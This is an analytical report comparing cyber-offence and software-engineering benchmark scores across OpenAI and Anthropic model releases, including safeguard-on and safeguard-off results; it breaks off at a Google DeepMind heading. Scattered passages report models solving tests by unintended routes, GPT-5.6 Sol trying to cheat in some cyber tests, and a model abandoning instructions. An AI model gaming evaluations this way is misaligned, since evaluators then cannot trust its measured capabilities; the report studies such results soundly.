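| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 3 | 93.3% | 10 of 10 |

GPT-5.2 Thinking's 47% is 7 out of 15, which counts four scenarios that OpenAI never ran as failures. The model scored 63.6% on the 11 that OpenAI ran. Its score on all 15 could have been from 47% to 73%, but the lower end is more likely because GPT-5.2-Codex failed all four of the scenarios that GPT-5.2 Thinking wasn't run on.

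The last column leaves out the Leaked Token scenario, which OpenAI changed between releases. GPT-5.2-Codex was the first model to pass it, but OpenAI found that it had used an unintended route. OpenAI closed that route before testing GPT-5.3-Codex, which failed. Because the two models attempted different versions of the scenario, the newer model's failure is not evidence that it was worse.

The February card also contradicts itself about this scenario. In its text, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved Leaked Token, but in its table, that model failed and GPT-5.2-Codex passed. The table is almost certainly right. It matches the December and March cards, and the 60% and 53.3% totals are correct only if GPT-5.2-Codex was the one that passed.

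A second scenario, HTTPS Oracle, has a similar but smaller problem. GPT-5.3-Codex at first recovered a password from a logging service that exposed secrets by mistake. After OpenAI fixed this, the model solved the scenario as intended. The older models' results probably come from the version with the mistake, so each of their counts could be off by at most one.

In February, GPT-5.3-Codex passed all ten older scenarios other than Leaked Token. Scores on those ten could not improve further, so every later change in the Cyber Range score comes from Leaked Token and the four newest scenarios.

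### Where cyber and coding scores parted

**GPT-5.2-Codex** is a version of GPT-5.2 that OpenAI trained for programming. It scored the same as GPT-5.2 Thinking on OpenAI PRs, but higher on the CTF set and about 18 points higher on CVE-Bench. OpenAI credits compaction for part of the CTF result and says working across several context windows also helped on CVE-Bench. The gap may therefore be due more to working time than to hacking skill. GPT-5.2-Codex also beat GPT-5.2 Thinking at replicating AI research papers, another long task.

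The split is clearer for **GPT-5.3-Codex**, which passed 12 Cyber Range scenarios, up from 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex, but had the same CTF score. Its Monorepo-Bench score was about the same, and it did slightly worse on 20 research and engineering problems from inside OpenAI. Both models used compaction on the CTF challenges, so this time compaction is not an obvious explanation for the split.

Luck is not a good explanation either, because OpenAI read the runs and describes what changed. In one of the new scenarios, earlier models succeeded only when OpenAI gave them specific technical details, while GPT-5.3-Codex found the way in and completed the attack without help. Another scenario required the model to keep control of a machine over an unreliable connection, with a lot of waiting and guesswork. The CTF set tests isolated skills, so it could easily miss an improvement in sustaining a long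 operation. Monorepo-Bench might miss it too if its code changes take much less planning than these scenarios.

OpenAI says that **GPT-5.4** closely matched GPT-5.3-Codex, and the scores don't support a stronger claim, such as that cyber ability fell while coding improved. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than earlier models on Monorepo-Bench, while the Cyber Range score fell from 80% to 73.3%. That fall comes from a single scenario, Firewall Evasion, and a model that succeeds on 5% of its attempts at a scenario has a 44% chance of failing all 16 attempts. The CVE-Bench score fell by only four successes out of 102.

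OpenAI released GPT-5.4 mini twelve days later and tested it on three of the same measures.

| Test | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Professional CTF, pass@12 | 88.23% | 81.32% |
| CVE-Bench, pass@1 | 86.27% | 83.33% |
| Monorepo-Bench, pass@1 | 59.33% | 54.00% |

The mini version is somewhat worse than the larger model at everything, so its capture-the-flag and software engineering scores are both lower. It still scored higher on both cyber tests than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had scored 76% and 80% four months earlier. OpenAI nevertheless rated the mini version below High.

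**GPT-5.5** passed three more Cyber Range scenarios than GPT-5.4 and saturated the CTF set. Its coding scores barely changed. The SWE-bench Pro score reportedly rose by about one point (about seven of the 731 public tasks), which is well within chance variation, and the Monorepo-Bench score rose slightly. On 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, GPT-5.5 had the highest score so far, 50.5%, but OpenAI says this was not a significant improvement over GPT-5.4.

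A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so the 20-point rise in the hacking score and the one-point rise in the coding score can't be compared directly as gains in ability. If a model's chance of success per attempt rises from 2% to 10%, its chance of passing the scenario rises from 28% to 81%. OpenAI attributes the higher pass rate to GPT-5.5's persistence.

Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute suggest that GPT-5.5 did improve at cyber tasks, but by less than the Cyber Range results imply. On the institute's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% at pass@1 and 90.5% at pass@5, compared with 52.4% and 71.4% for GPT-5.4. The margins of error are between 13 and 20 points, so neither gain is certain. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found that GPT-5.5 did better than earlier GPT models on CTF challenges, but its experts saw only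 a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex when they worked with the model themselves.

The broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro are another reason to be careful about its flat score, because a model near 58% can legitimately gain only perhaps 12 more points. A large improvement could still have been visible within that range.

### Irregular's results

Irregular tested each of these models for OpenAI. It has a suite of short "atomic" challenges that each test a single skill, and CyScenarioBench, a set of 11 long attacks that require planning and recovery from mistakes. The first three columns of figures are average success rates on the atomic challenges.

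| Model and date of report | Network attacks | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Evading detection | CyScenarioBench challenges solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, Dec 2025 | 79% | 80% | 49% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, Feb 2026 | 68% | 75% | 52% | – |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, Feb 2026 | 100% | 80% | 53% | 1 (reported in March) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Feb 2026 | 86% | 72% | 53% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, Mar 2026 | 88% | 73% | 48% | 5 |
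| GPT-5.5, Apr 2026 | 98% | 92% | 54% | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 98% | 91% | 56% | 7 |

Irregular's results do not support the jump that OpenAI found with GPT-5.3-Codex. The older GPT-5.2 Thinking matched or beat it in every category, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the long scenarios, which should have suited the abilities OpenAI had observed on its Cyber Range. Irregular and OpenAI also ranked GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 differently. GPT-5.3-Codex scored slightly higher on OpenAI's Cyber Range, but on CyScenarioBench it solved no challenges and GPT-5.4 solved five.

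The harness may explain much of this. Irregular ran GPT-5.2 Thinking in its own harness but ran GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. There, the model often asked for hints or gave up, against its instructions, and Irregular had to restart it. The two results for GPT-5.2-Codex also differ by 11 points on network attacks, although the model had not changed, so differences of that size between Irregular's reports are weak evidence of differences between the models.

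The improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is more convincing because it appears in several measures. GPT-5.5 solved all the atomic challenges, including three that GPT-5.4 had failed. Its average success rate on CyScenarioBench was 26%, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 (reported earlier as 11%), and each success cost 2.7 times less in computing fees. OpenAI and its outside testers agree that GPT-5.5 was better at hacking than GPT-5.4, though scores on the coding tests changed little.

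GPT-5.5 solved 7 of the 11 CyScenarioBench challenges (64%) at least once, but only about a quarter of its attempts succeeded, so its score depends heavily on the measure used.

### A new CTF set and the end of Monorepo-Bench

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI chose 63 challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved even with a lot of computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, scored 96.7%, so the new set was already saturated. Terra, the middle model, scored higher than GPT-5.5, and Luna, the smallest, scored between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

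Scores on the new set are not comparable with scores on the old one. OpenAI also does not state how many attempts the 96.7% reflects, whereas it specified pass@12 for the old set. Comparing later models with GPT-5.3-Codex on the new set would also be unfair, because OpenAI selected the challenges based on that model's failures. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, so the same model would likely do better on a second try. This selection affects the ranking of the later models less.

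The coding record has a gap at the same point because OpenAI dropped Monorepo-Bench, which it said was becoming saturated. That is surprising, since GPT-5.4 had scored only 59.33% in March and GPT-5.5 only slightly more. Either GPT-5.6 improved a great deal, or the practical maximum is far below 100% because some tasks are faulty or ambiguous. OpenAI gives no score that would show which explanation is right.

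The new tests in this part of the card cover AI research more than ordinary software engineering. They include writing fast code for OpenAI's own hardware and speeding up the training of a small language model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 on several of them, including the one with 41 research bugs, where OpenAI calls the gain meaningful. It also scored well above GPT-5.5 on Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, but that test is too flawed and contaminated to show how much the model improved.

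Outside evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber capabilities gave mixed results. Irregular judged it equal to GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. On FrontierCyber, a new Irregular test in which models look for unknown vulnerabilities in current products, it solved 19 of 197 challenges, while GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205. UK AISI found a larger difference. GPT-5.6 Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. UK AISI also caught GPT-5.6 Sol trying to cheat in 12% of its agent-based cyber tests, slightly less often than GPT-5.5.

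### Tests for the next danger level

The Preparedness Framework has a level above High called "Critical". A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI introduced VulnLMP with GPT-5.5 because prepared challenges with a known solution can't show whether a model can do this.

VulnLMP gives a model the source code of widely used software, including browsers, and a harness that can run many lines of investigation at once for days. The model has to decide where to look, build its own tools and discard false leads. A crash counts only as a lead. Stronger evidence requires a repeatable result and confirmation from a separate checking system that it affects security.

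OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 ran investigations lasting several days and found credible weaknesses, but did not produce a complete working attack. Its main difficulty was judging which leads deserved more effort. OpenAI reports much the same for GPT-5.6 Sol, although that model used fewer tokens to recognise dead ends and got further with one weakness that GPT-5.5 could only use to cause a crash. VulnLMP is probably more informative about real danger than a CTF set, but it has no percentage score, so it can't show by how much one model is better than another.

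ExploitBench, which is scored as a percentage, consists of 41 already repaired vulnerabilities in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives the vulnerable code, a short description of the vulnerability and the repair. Because the model doesn't have to find the vulnerability, the test measures only whether it can turn a known one into an attack.

For each vulnerability, a program checks for 16 capabilities, which range from reaching the faulty code to taking full control of the program. The model gets five runs, and a capability counts if it appears in any of them:

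score = average over the 41 vulnerabilities of (capabilities shown in at least one of five runs ÷ 16)

A model can therefore earn partial credit, which most CTF challenges don't give. But scoring pools the five runs, so a model can get a full score for one vulnerability without showing all 16 capabilities in any single run.

OpenAI ran two other new tests on the GPT-5.6 models. ExploitGym uses 869 known vulnerabilities and gives credit only for a complete attack that exploits the intended one. SEC-bench Pro tests whether models can find vulnerabilities, using 183 from two JavaScript programs. OpenAI uses all three tests to compare models and has not set a danger threshold for any of them.

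### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026 and reportedly scored 100% on ExploitBench. A score of 100% means the model achieved all 656 possible results (16 capabilities for each of 41 vulnerabilities) at least once across five runs. ExploitBench could therefore no longer measure improvement, two months after it first appeared in an OpenAI card.

Contamination makes the perfect score harder to interpret. Every vulnerability in the test was already public, and researchers often publish detailed accounts of how to exploit vulnerabilities once a fix is available, so a model trained later may have been trained on them. OpenAI therefore used a port of the test, built from vulnerabilities dating from June to August 2026, which are less likely to be in the training data. A high score on the port would be much better evidence of skill than the original 100%. A lower score could mean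 either that Astra had memorised solutions to the original test or that the newer vulnerabilities were harder to exploit. Running GPT-5.6 Sol on both versions would help to separate the two explanations. If Sol's score fell by about as much as Astra's, the newer vulnerabilities would probably be harder, while a much larger fall for Astra would point to memorisation.

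## What did Anthropic report from Claude 2 to Claude Opus 5.5?

Anthropic ran the public capture-the-flag (CTF) set Cybench on several releases, but it kept changing which challenges it ran and later corrected its grading, which makes the scores harder to compare. Claude Opus 4.5 now has three different Cybench scores as a result. Anthropic's coding scores are steadier and usually rose along with its cyber scores, but Claude Opus 4.6 improved a good deal at hacking without improving on SWE-bench Verified.

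The clearest figures for the first models come from outside researchers. Claude 3 Opus resolved about twice as many of the original SWE-bench tasks as Claude 2. Claude 3's results on student hacking competition challenges suggest contamination, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 17.5% on Cybench is a better starting point for hacking scores.

Anthropic tests cyber skill under its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the policy set no danger threshold for it, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. In the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic said it was unsure whether a single cyberattack could cause damage on the scale the policy addresses, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. That card was also the first in some time to cover coding in detail. Anthropic left a general capabilities section out of the previous five cards, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Haiku 4.5, and published those results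 in launch posts.

### The scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on

Most of the figures in the table come from Anthropic's system cards. The SWE-bench Pro scores for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from *Claude Mythos Preview*, the summary of that model's results. CyberGym is a set of about 1,500 known vulnerabilities in real software. In the Firefox test, the model has to build a working attack on part of the browser. Cybench and CyberGym scores are pass@1. For Mythos Preview and later models, the table gives cyber scores without safeguards where Anthropic reports scores both with and without them. A dash means no score is listed.

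| Release | Cybench | Tests on real software | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 17.5% (40 challenges, outside test) | – | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Feb 2025 | – | – | 63.7% (489 tasks) | – |
| Opus 4, May 2025 | – | – | 72.5% | – |
| Opus 4.1, Aug 2025 | – | – | 74.5% | – |
| Sonnet 4.5, Sept 2025 | 60% | CyberGym 29.8% | 77.2% | 43.7% (outside test) |
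| Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | 82% (39 challenges) | CyberGym 51.0% | 80.9% | 52.0% |
| Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | 93% (37 challenges) | CyberGym 66.6% | 80.8% | 53.4% |
| Mythos Preview, Apr 2026 | 100% (35 challenges) | CyberGym 83.1%; Firefox 70.8% | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| Opus 4.7, Apr 2026 | – | CyberGym 73.1%; Firefox 1.2% | Coding above Opus 4.6 | – |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | – | CyberGym 78.8%; Firefox 8.8% | Above Opus 4.7 on nearly all capability tests | – |
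| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | – | Mythos 5 modestly above Mythos Preview | – | – |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | – | Well below Mythos 5.1 | 97.0% (Vals AI) | – |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Sept 2026 | – | Equal to or above Mythos 5 | – | – |
| Opus 5.5, Sept 2026 | – | – | – | – |

The coding scores are averages over several tries, and do not include the higher scores that Anthropic got by choosing among parallel attempts.

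Anthropic may also have measured the cyber and coding scores of one release on slightly different models. During training it saves versions of a model, called snapshots, some of which lack the training to refuse harmful requests. For many of Opus 4.5's dangerous-capability tests, Anthropic says it reported the highest score from any snapshot. Anthropic's coding scores normally come from the released model.

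### Cybench from 17.5% to 100%

A Claude model's Cybench score depends on which system card it comes from. Anthropic left out one of the 40 challenges in the card for Opus 4.5, three in the card for Opus 4.6, and five in the card for Mythos Preview, mostly because of problems with its infrastructure. This table shows pass@1 scores from each card. The last column gives values read off Anthropic's chart, as reported in one online summary.

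| Model | Opus 4.5 card, 39 challenges | Opus 4.6 card, 37 challenges | Mythos Preview card, 35 challenges, regraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 60% | – |
| Opus 4.5 | 82% | 79% | 89% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | – | – | 96% |
| Opus 4.6 | – | 93% | 100% |
| Mythos Preview | – | – | 100% |

Opus 4.5 has a score in every column. Removing two challenges can't fully explain its drop from 82% to 79%. Even if the model had always solved both, its score on the other 37 would be about 81%. Anthropic must have changed something else, perhaps by rerunning the test or choosing a slightly different set of challenges.

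The rise to 89% has a clearer cause. In its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic warns that the new figures may not match earlier ones because it found that it had marked some correct answers wrong. Opus 4.5's 79% corresponds to about 29 of 37 challenges solved per attempt on average. Dropping two challenges that the model always failed would have raised the score only to about 84%. Corrected grading, possibly together with new runs, probably accounts for the remaining five points or more.

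A change of metric causes more confusion than any of these corrections. Anthropic generally ran each challenge 30 times, so the same runs give both a pass@1 and a pass@30 score. Before the regrading, Opus 4.6 scored 100% at pass@30 because it solved every challenge at least once, but 93% at pass@1 because about one run in 14 failed.

Anthropic's summary of Opus 4.6's cyber risks gives the pass@30 figure of 100% in the same sentence as a pass@1 score for CyberGym. Comparing that 100% with Opus 4.5's 82% would suggest a gain of 18 points, but the gain at pass@1 on the same 37 challenges was 14 points.

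A list of Cybench scores can mix three different metrics. Meta reports pass@10 for open-weight models. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at each challenge but reports pass@1, which was 100% because all 350 attempts succeeded. Zhang and colleagues' 17.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from a single attempt with an early harness.

Since Anthropic's cards give pass@1 for every model from Sonnet 4.5 on, it is possible to rebuild that part of the series on one metric:

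- On 37 challenges, before the regrading, Sonnet 4.5 scored 60%, Opus 4.5 scored 79% and Opus 4.6 scored 93%.
- On 35 challenges, after the regrading, Opus 4.5 scored 89%, Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%, and Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100%.

The two lines shouldn't be joined, because Sonnet 4.5 has no regraded score and its 60% may be too low if the grading errors affected it too.

The regrading also shows that Cybench stopped being useful earlier than the original figures suggested. In those figures, Opus 4.6 failed some attempts and Mythos Preview was the first model to succeed every time. In the corrected figures, Opus 4.6's score already rounds to 100%, so Cybench can't distinguish the two models, even though they differ greatly on other cyber tests.

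A perfect score is also less impressive in 2026 than it would have been in 2024. Opus 4.5's training data included public web pages up to May 2025, after all four original competitions had taken place and Zhang and colleagues had published the set. Anthropic filters test material out of its training data but admits the filters miss some documents. In one case, Opus 4.5 gave the correct answer to a mathematics competition question after its working had led to a different answer, which suggests that it had memorised the correct one.

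Anthropic declared Cybench saturated in the card for Opus 4.6. It went further in its summary, where it described all of its current cyber tests as saturated. That is too strong. The model had solved only two thirds of CyberGym, and Anthropic's wider CTF suite also contained challenges that it never solved:

| Type of challenge | Solved by Opus 4.6 at least once in 30 attempts |
|---|---|
| Web | 13 of 13 |
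| Cryptography | 16 of 18 |
| Exploiting programs on a remote server | 5 of 7 |
| Reverse engineering | 6 of 6 |
| Networks | 5 of 5 |

The suite includes the Cybench challenges, all of which Opus 4.6 solved, so the four it missed must come from the rest of the suite. These counts are a poor basis for comparison with other releases because Anthropic's figures for the size of the suite are inconsistent. Anthropic describes 15 web challenges but reports results for 13, and describes four network challenges but reports results for five. The Opus 4.5 card reports results for six network challenges.

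In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic said it was considering whether to report any CTF results in future. By Opus 4.8, the cyber section of its system card no longer included Cybench.

### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The table shows the results that allow a comparison.

| Test | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
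| Cybench, 37 challenges | 79% | 93% | +14 points |
| Cybench, 35 challenges, regraded | 89% | 100% | +11 |
| CyberGym | 51.0% | 66.6% | +15.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | 80.8% | −0.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 52.0% | 53.4% | +1.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.2% | 77.8% | +1.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.8% | 65.4% | +5.6 |
| OpenRCA | 26.9% | 34.9% | +8.0 |

SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 repair tasks in nine programming languages. OpenRCA has 335 cases in which the model must read the records of a failed business system and work out which part failed, when and why.

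Scores on both cyber tests clearly improved at pass@1. On the 37 Cybench challenges, the share of failed attempts fell from 21% to 7%. The 15.6-point gain on CyberGym is less likely to be luck, because it represents about 235 more tasks solved. Anthropic's staff also found Opus 4.6 noticeably more capable when they tried to use it for hacking, although it failed many of their hardest tasks.

Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Verified was flat even though its test conditions were no worse than Opus 4.5's. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% without extended thinking, which lets the model reason for longer before it answers. Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 with thinking on at maximum effort and averaged its score over 25 trials. Adding a prompt to use tools more often and write its own tests raised the score only to 81.4%.

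The faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified are only part of the explanation. They left little room to improve on Opus 4.5's score, but Opus 4.6 also gained little on SWE-bench Pro, where both models scored well below the level at which faulty tasks become the main obstacle. On the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that should take a person more than an hour, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average, similar to Opus 4.5. There was probably room to improve on these tasks, since DeepSeek V4 Pro later passed all 45, though perhaps partly from memory.

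Opus 4.6 did improve at other technical work. On Terminal-Bench, it scored 65.4% at maximum effort and 61.1% at medium, compared with 59.8% for Opus 4.5, so its gain came partly from the higher effort setting. Terminal-Bench and OpenRCA both require the model to investigate an unfamiliar system, which is also a large part of solving a CTF challenge, whereas a SWE-bench repair task starts from a description of the fault. The change from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is therefore good evidence that hacking scores can rise while repair scores stay level, but it doesn't show that all of the model's coding-related skills stayed level.

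The previous step, from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, looks quite different. Scores rose by 19 points on Cybench, 21.2 on CyberGym, 8.8 on Terminal-Bench and 3.7 on SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4.5 was also the first Claude model to solve one of Anthropic's network challenges without help. When Anthropic surveyed 16 of its researchers about Opus 4.6, none rated the improvement over Opus 4.5 as larger than the improvement from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5.

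### The tests that replaced Cybench

CyberGym (Wang et al., 2025) uses real open-source projects instead of systems built for a competition. In each of its 1,507 tasks, the model receives a general description of a known vulnerability and has to find it in the project and trigger it. Crashing the program in some other way doesn't count towards the score, though Anthropic's chart shows such cases separately. Anthropic gives the model one attempt at each task.

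The size of the set makes small differences more meaningful than on Cybench. One challenge is worth nearly three percentage points on a 37-challenge version of Cybench, and less than a tenth of a point on CyberGym. The standard error of a single CyberGym run is a little over one point, so a gap of five points between two models is unlikely to be luck. (The Opus 4.5 card has 1,505 tasks and a score of 50.63% averaged over five runs, which hardly differs from the 51.0% that Anthropic gave later.)

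CyberGym tests whether a model can find and trigger a known vulnerability, but not whether it can use the vulnerability to take control of a program. Anthropic tests this separately on Firefox 147, an outdated version. The model receives 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 found, caused by vulnerabilities that Mozilla has since fixed. It has to choose a promising crash and develop it into an attack that copies a secret file. Anthropic runs the test five times for each group, for a total of 250 attempts, and gives half credit for partial control of the program and full credit for a complete attack. The test uses only Firefox's JavaScript engine, without several of the browser's other defences, so success does not mean that the model could break into a normal installation.

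| Model, without safeguards | CyberGym | Firefox: complete attack | Firefox: at least partial control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 66.6% | – | 15.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 73.1% | 1.2% | 35.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.8% | 8.8% | 68.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 83.1% | 70.8% | 86.8% |

Most of these figures come from Anthropic's Opus 4.8 card. The Firefox score for Opus 4.6 comes from an earlier run reported in *Firefox 147*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card. Mythos Preview scored 84% for at least partial control in that run and 86.8% in the later one, so differences of a few points between cards mean little.

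The gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview depends heavily on the skill tested. Opus 4.8 triggers 95% as many of CyberGym's known vulnerabilities as Mythos Preview. On Firefox, it completes 22 attacks in 250 attempts, compared with 177 for Mythos Preview.

The 70.8% score shows that Mythos Preview can reliably recognise and use the best bugs available, not that it can turn 70% of browser vulnerabilities into attacks. Anthropic found that almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, even when the model started from a different crash. When Anthropic removed those bugs, the model still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of attempts, but the share of complete attacks fell to 4.4% (11 of 250). Opus 4.6 scored 7.6% on the reduced version, all of it for partial control. Sonnet 4.6 did better without the two bugs than with them. Anthropic thinks that Sonnet 4.6 recognised them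 as promising and wasted its attempts on them, and that it explored more widely when they were absent.

A third test, which Anthropic calls OSS-Fuzz after the Google project it draws on, doesn't tell the model where a vulnerability might be. The model starts from one of about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects. It scores 0.2 for causing a crash that affects memory safety and more for greater control, up to 1.0 for an opening that could lead to a working attack.

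- Mythos Preview scored something on 76.7% of the targets and reached 1.0 on 12 of them.
- Opus 4.8 scored something on 38.5% of the targets and never got above 0.6.
- Opus 4.7 was about as capable as Opus 4.8 overall, and reached 0.8 on three targets.

Mythos Preview led both Opus models by a wide margin on OSS-Fuzz, as it had on Firefox. Opus 4.8 made clear gains over Opus 4.7 on CyberGym and Firefox, but not on OSS-Fuzz. The ability to search for bugs without a hint may have improved less between those releases.

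In tests by outside evaluators, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of their private cyber ranges. It also completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert over ten hours. It did not complete a range that imitated industrial control equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed environment for running programs). The evaluators' networks had no active defences, but the model was still making progress when it reached their limit on how much text it could process, so it would probably have done better with a higher limit.

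### Did Anthropic hold back cyber skill in Opus 4.7?

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 for general use nine days after it announced Mythos Preview, which it had restricted to selected companies and open-source projects because of that model's cyber skills. Bathgate reports in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’* (2026) that Anthropic said it had tried during training to lower Opus 4.7's cyber skills in particular, and that it highlighted improvements in software engineering. The Decoder also describes both the attempt to limit cyber skills and a large improvement in coding.

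Anthropic tried to reduce the model's skill. It says that it "experimented" with the reduction, which doesn't mean that the experiment worked, and it has not said how much skill the model lost.

The CyberGym scores probably do not contradict the idea of a reduction. Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%, 6.5 points above the 66.6% in Opus 4.6's own card, but Anthropic's launch chart for Opus 4.7 reportedly gives Opus 4.6 a score of 73.8%. Opus 4.6 had not changed, so the extra 7.2 points probably come from a better harness or different settings. Against that newer score, Opus 4.7 is 0.7 points lower, a difference of about 11 tasks that is well within chance variation.

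CyberGym scores stayed level while coding improved, as might happen if Anthropic had successfully reduced the model's cyber skills. But on the Firefox test, Opus 4.6 gained at least partial control in 15.2% of attempts and Opus 4.7 in 35.2%. Although those scores come from separate runs, the 20-point difference is much larger than the three-point change between Mythos Preview's runs. If Anthropic did hold back some cyber skill, Opus 4.7 still got better at developing attacks.

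Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence that Anthropic deliberately reduced Opus 4.7's hacking ability than it may appear. Mythos Preview was the stronger model overall. It scored higher than Opus 4.6 by 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 24.4 on SWE-bench Pro, 16.6 on Terminal-Bench and 16.5 on CyberGym. A model that trails Mythos Preview in coding would probably trail it in hacking too, even if Anthropic had not held that model back.

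Opus 4.8's results make a complete separation between general and cyber capability look even less likely. It improved on Opus 4.7 in nearly all of Anthropic's capability tests, while its CyberGym score rose by 5.7 points and its complete Firefox attacks rose from 3 to 22 in 250 attempts. Anthropic describes it as somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests and substantially behind Mythos Preview.

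The scores suggest only that a developer may be able to slow the growth of some cyber skills while coding improves. Anthropic has not shown that it can do this for cyber skills in general. Its evidence lacks a control model trained in the same way as Opus 4.7 but without the attempt to reduce cyber skills. If the control did better than Opus 4.7 on CyberGym and the Firefox test but the same on coding tests, that would show that Anthropic had separated the two kinds of skill. Without that comparison, the flat CyberGym score could be a result of the experiment or of Anthropic's other training choices.

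Mythos Preview's CyberGym score of 83.1% matches the 0.83 in its original card, and Sonnet 4.6's score has not changed either. Anthropic may therefore have measured both models before it made whatever change raised Opus 4.6's score by 7.2 points. If so, Mythos Preview's true lead over Opus 4.8 is probably larger than 4.3 points.

### Scores with safeguards on

The scores so far show what the models can do when nothing blocks them. For customers, Anthropic runs separate programs that watch for cyber misuse and can block the exchange. Anthropic divides risky requests into three groups: prohibited uses, such as writing computer worms, which almost never have an innocent purpose; high-risk dual uses, such as developing attacks, which sometimes do; and ordinary dual uses, such as looking for vulnerabilities, which often do. For general releases, it planned to block the prohibited uses and most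 of the high-risk ones.

In the card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports the cyber scores of both recent Opus models with and without these safeguards.

| Test | Opus 4.7, off | Opus 4.7, on | Opus 4.8, off | Opus 4.8, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 73.1% | 7.1% | 78.8% | 1.0% |
| Firefox, at least partial control | 35.2% | 0% | 68.8% | 0% |
| OSS-Fuzz, reached 0.4 | – | – | 18.1% | 4.9% |

Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 solves about 86 more CyberGym tasks than Opus 4.7, but with them it solves only about 15, compared with about 107 for Opus 4.7. A chart of the scores with safeguards would therefore show a sharp drop between April and May 2026, even though the model had become more capable, because Anthropic had become better at blocking it.

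The safeguards are less complete on OSS-Fuzz, where Opus 4.8 still scored 0.4 on roughly 40 targets. Defenders also routinely look for unknown vulnerabilities, so Anthropic may block less of this work. On ExploitBench, which OpenAI also uses to test attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, Anthropic says the default safeguards stop the vast majority of attempts to develop an attack.

Anthropic reported Mythos Preview's scores only without safeguards. It gave the model to a small group of vetted partners who were meant to look for vulnerabilities, so it monitored their use but did not block it. Cybench scores up to Opus 4.6 don't need correcting for refusals, because Anthropic checked those runs and found no sign that refusals had lowered the scores.

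The scores with safeguards are the main guide to what an ordinary customer could do with Opus 4.8, though some users may find ways around the safeguards. The scores without safeguards allow a fair comparison with coding. Turning safeguards on would push the cyber score close to zero but leave the coding score almost unchanged, because an ordinary bug report should rarely trigger a cyber safeguard.

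### Fable, Mythos 5 and Opus 5

From June 2026, Anthropic released models under the names Fable and Mythos as well as Opus. Fable 5 was its most capable model for general use, and Anthropic described Mythos 5 in the same card. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development, but only modestly above Mythos Preview. The large jump in cyber skill had therefore come with Mythos Preview in April.

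Anthropic released Opus 5 in July and judged it no more capable overall than Fable 5, and about equal to Mythos 5 at AI research and development. In September, it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal cyber tests. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the card, including ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz and the Firefox test.

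This resembles the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in the spring, but coding is harder to judge because SWE-bench Verified is saturated. Opus 5's 97.0% on that test doesn't establish whether it also trailed the Mythos models in coding. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released later in September, has no matched pair of cyber and coding scores to compare.

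## What did Google DeepMind report from Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 4?

Only two Google DeepMind releases, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, have comparable scores on both cyber and software engineering tests. Scores on both kinds of test rose between the two releases. Comparisons between other releases are weaker, usually because Google changed the tasks, the tools or the number of attempts, or reported only its judgment of how dangerous the model was.

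### The scores from Gemini 1.0 on

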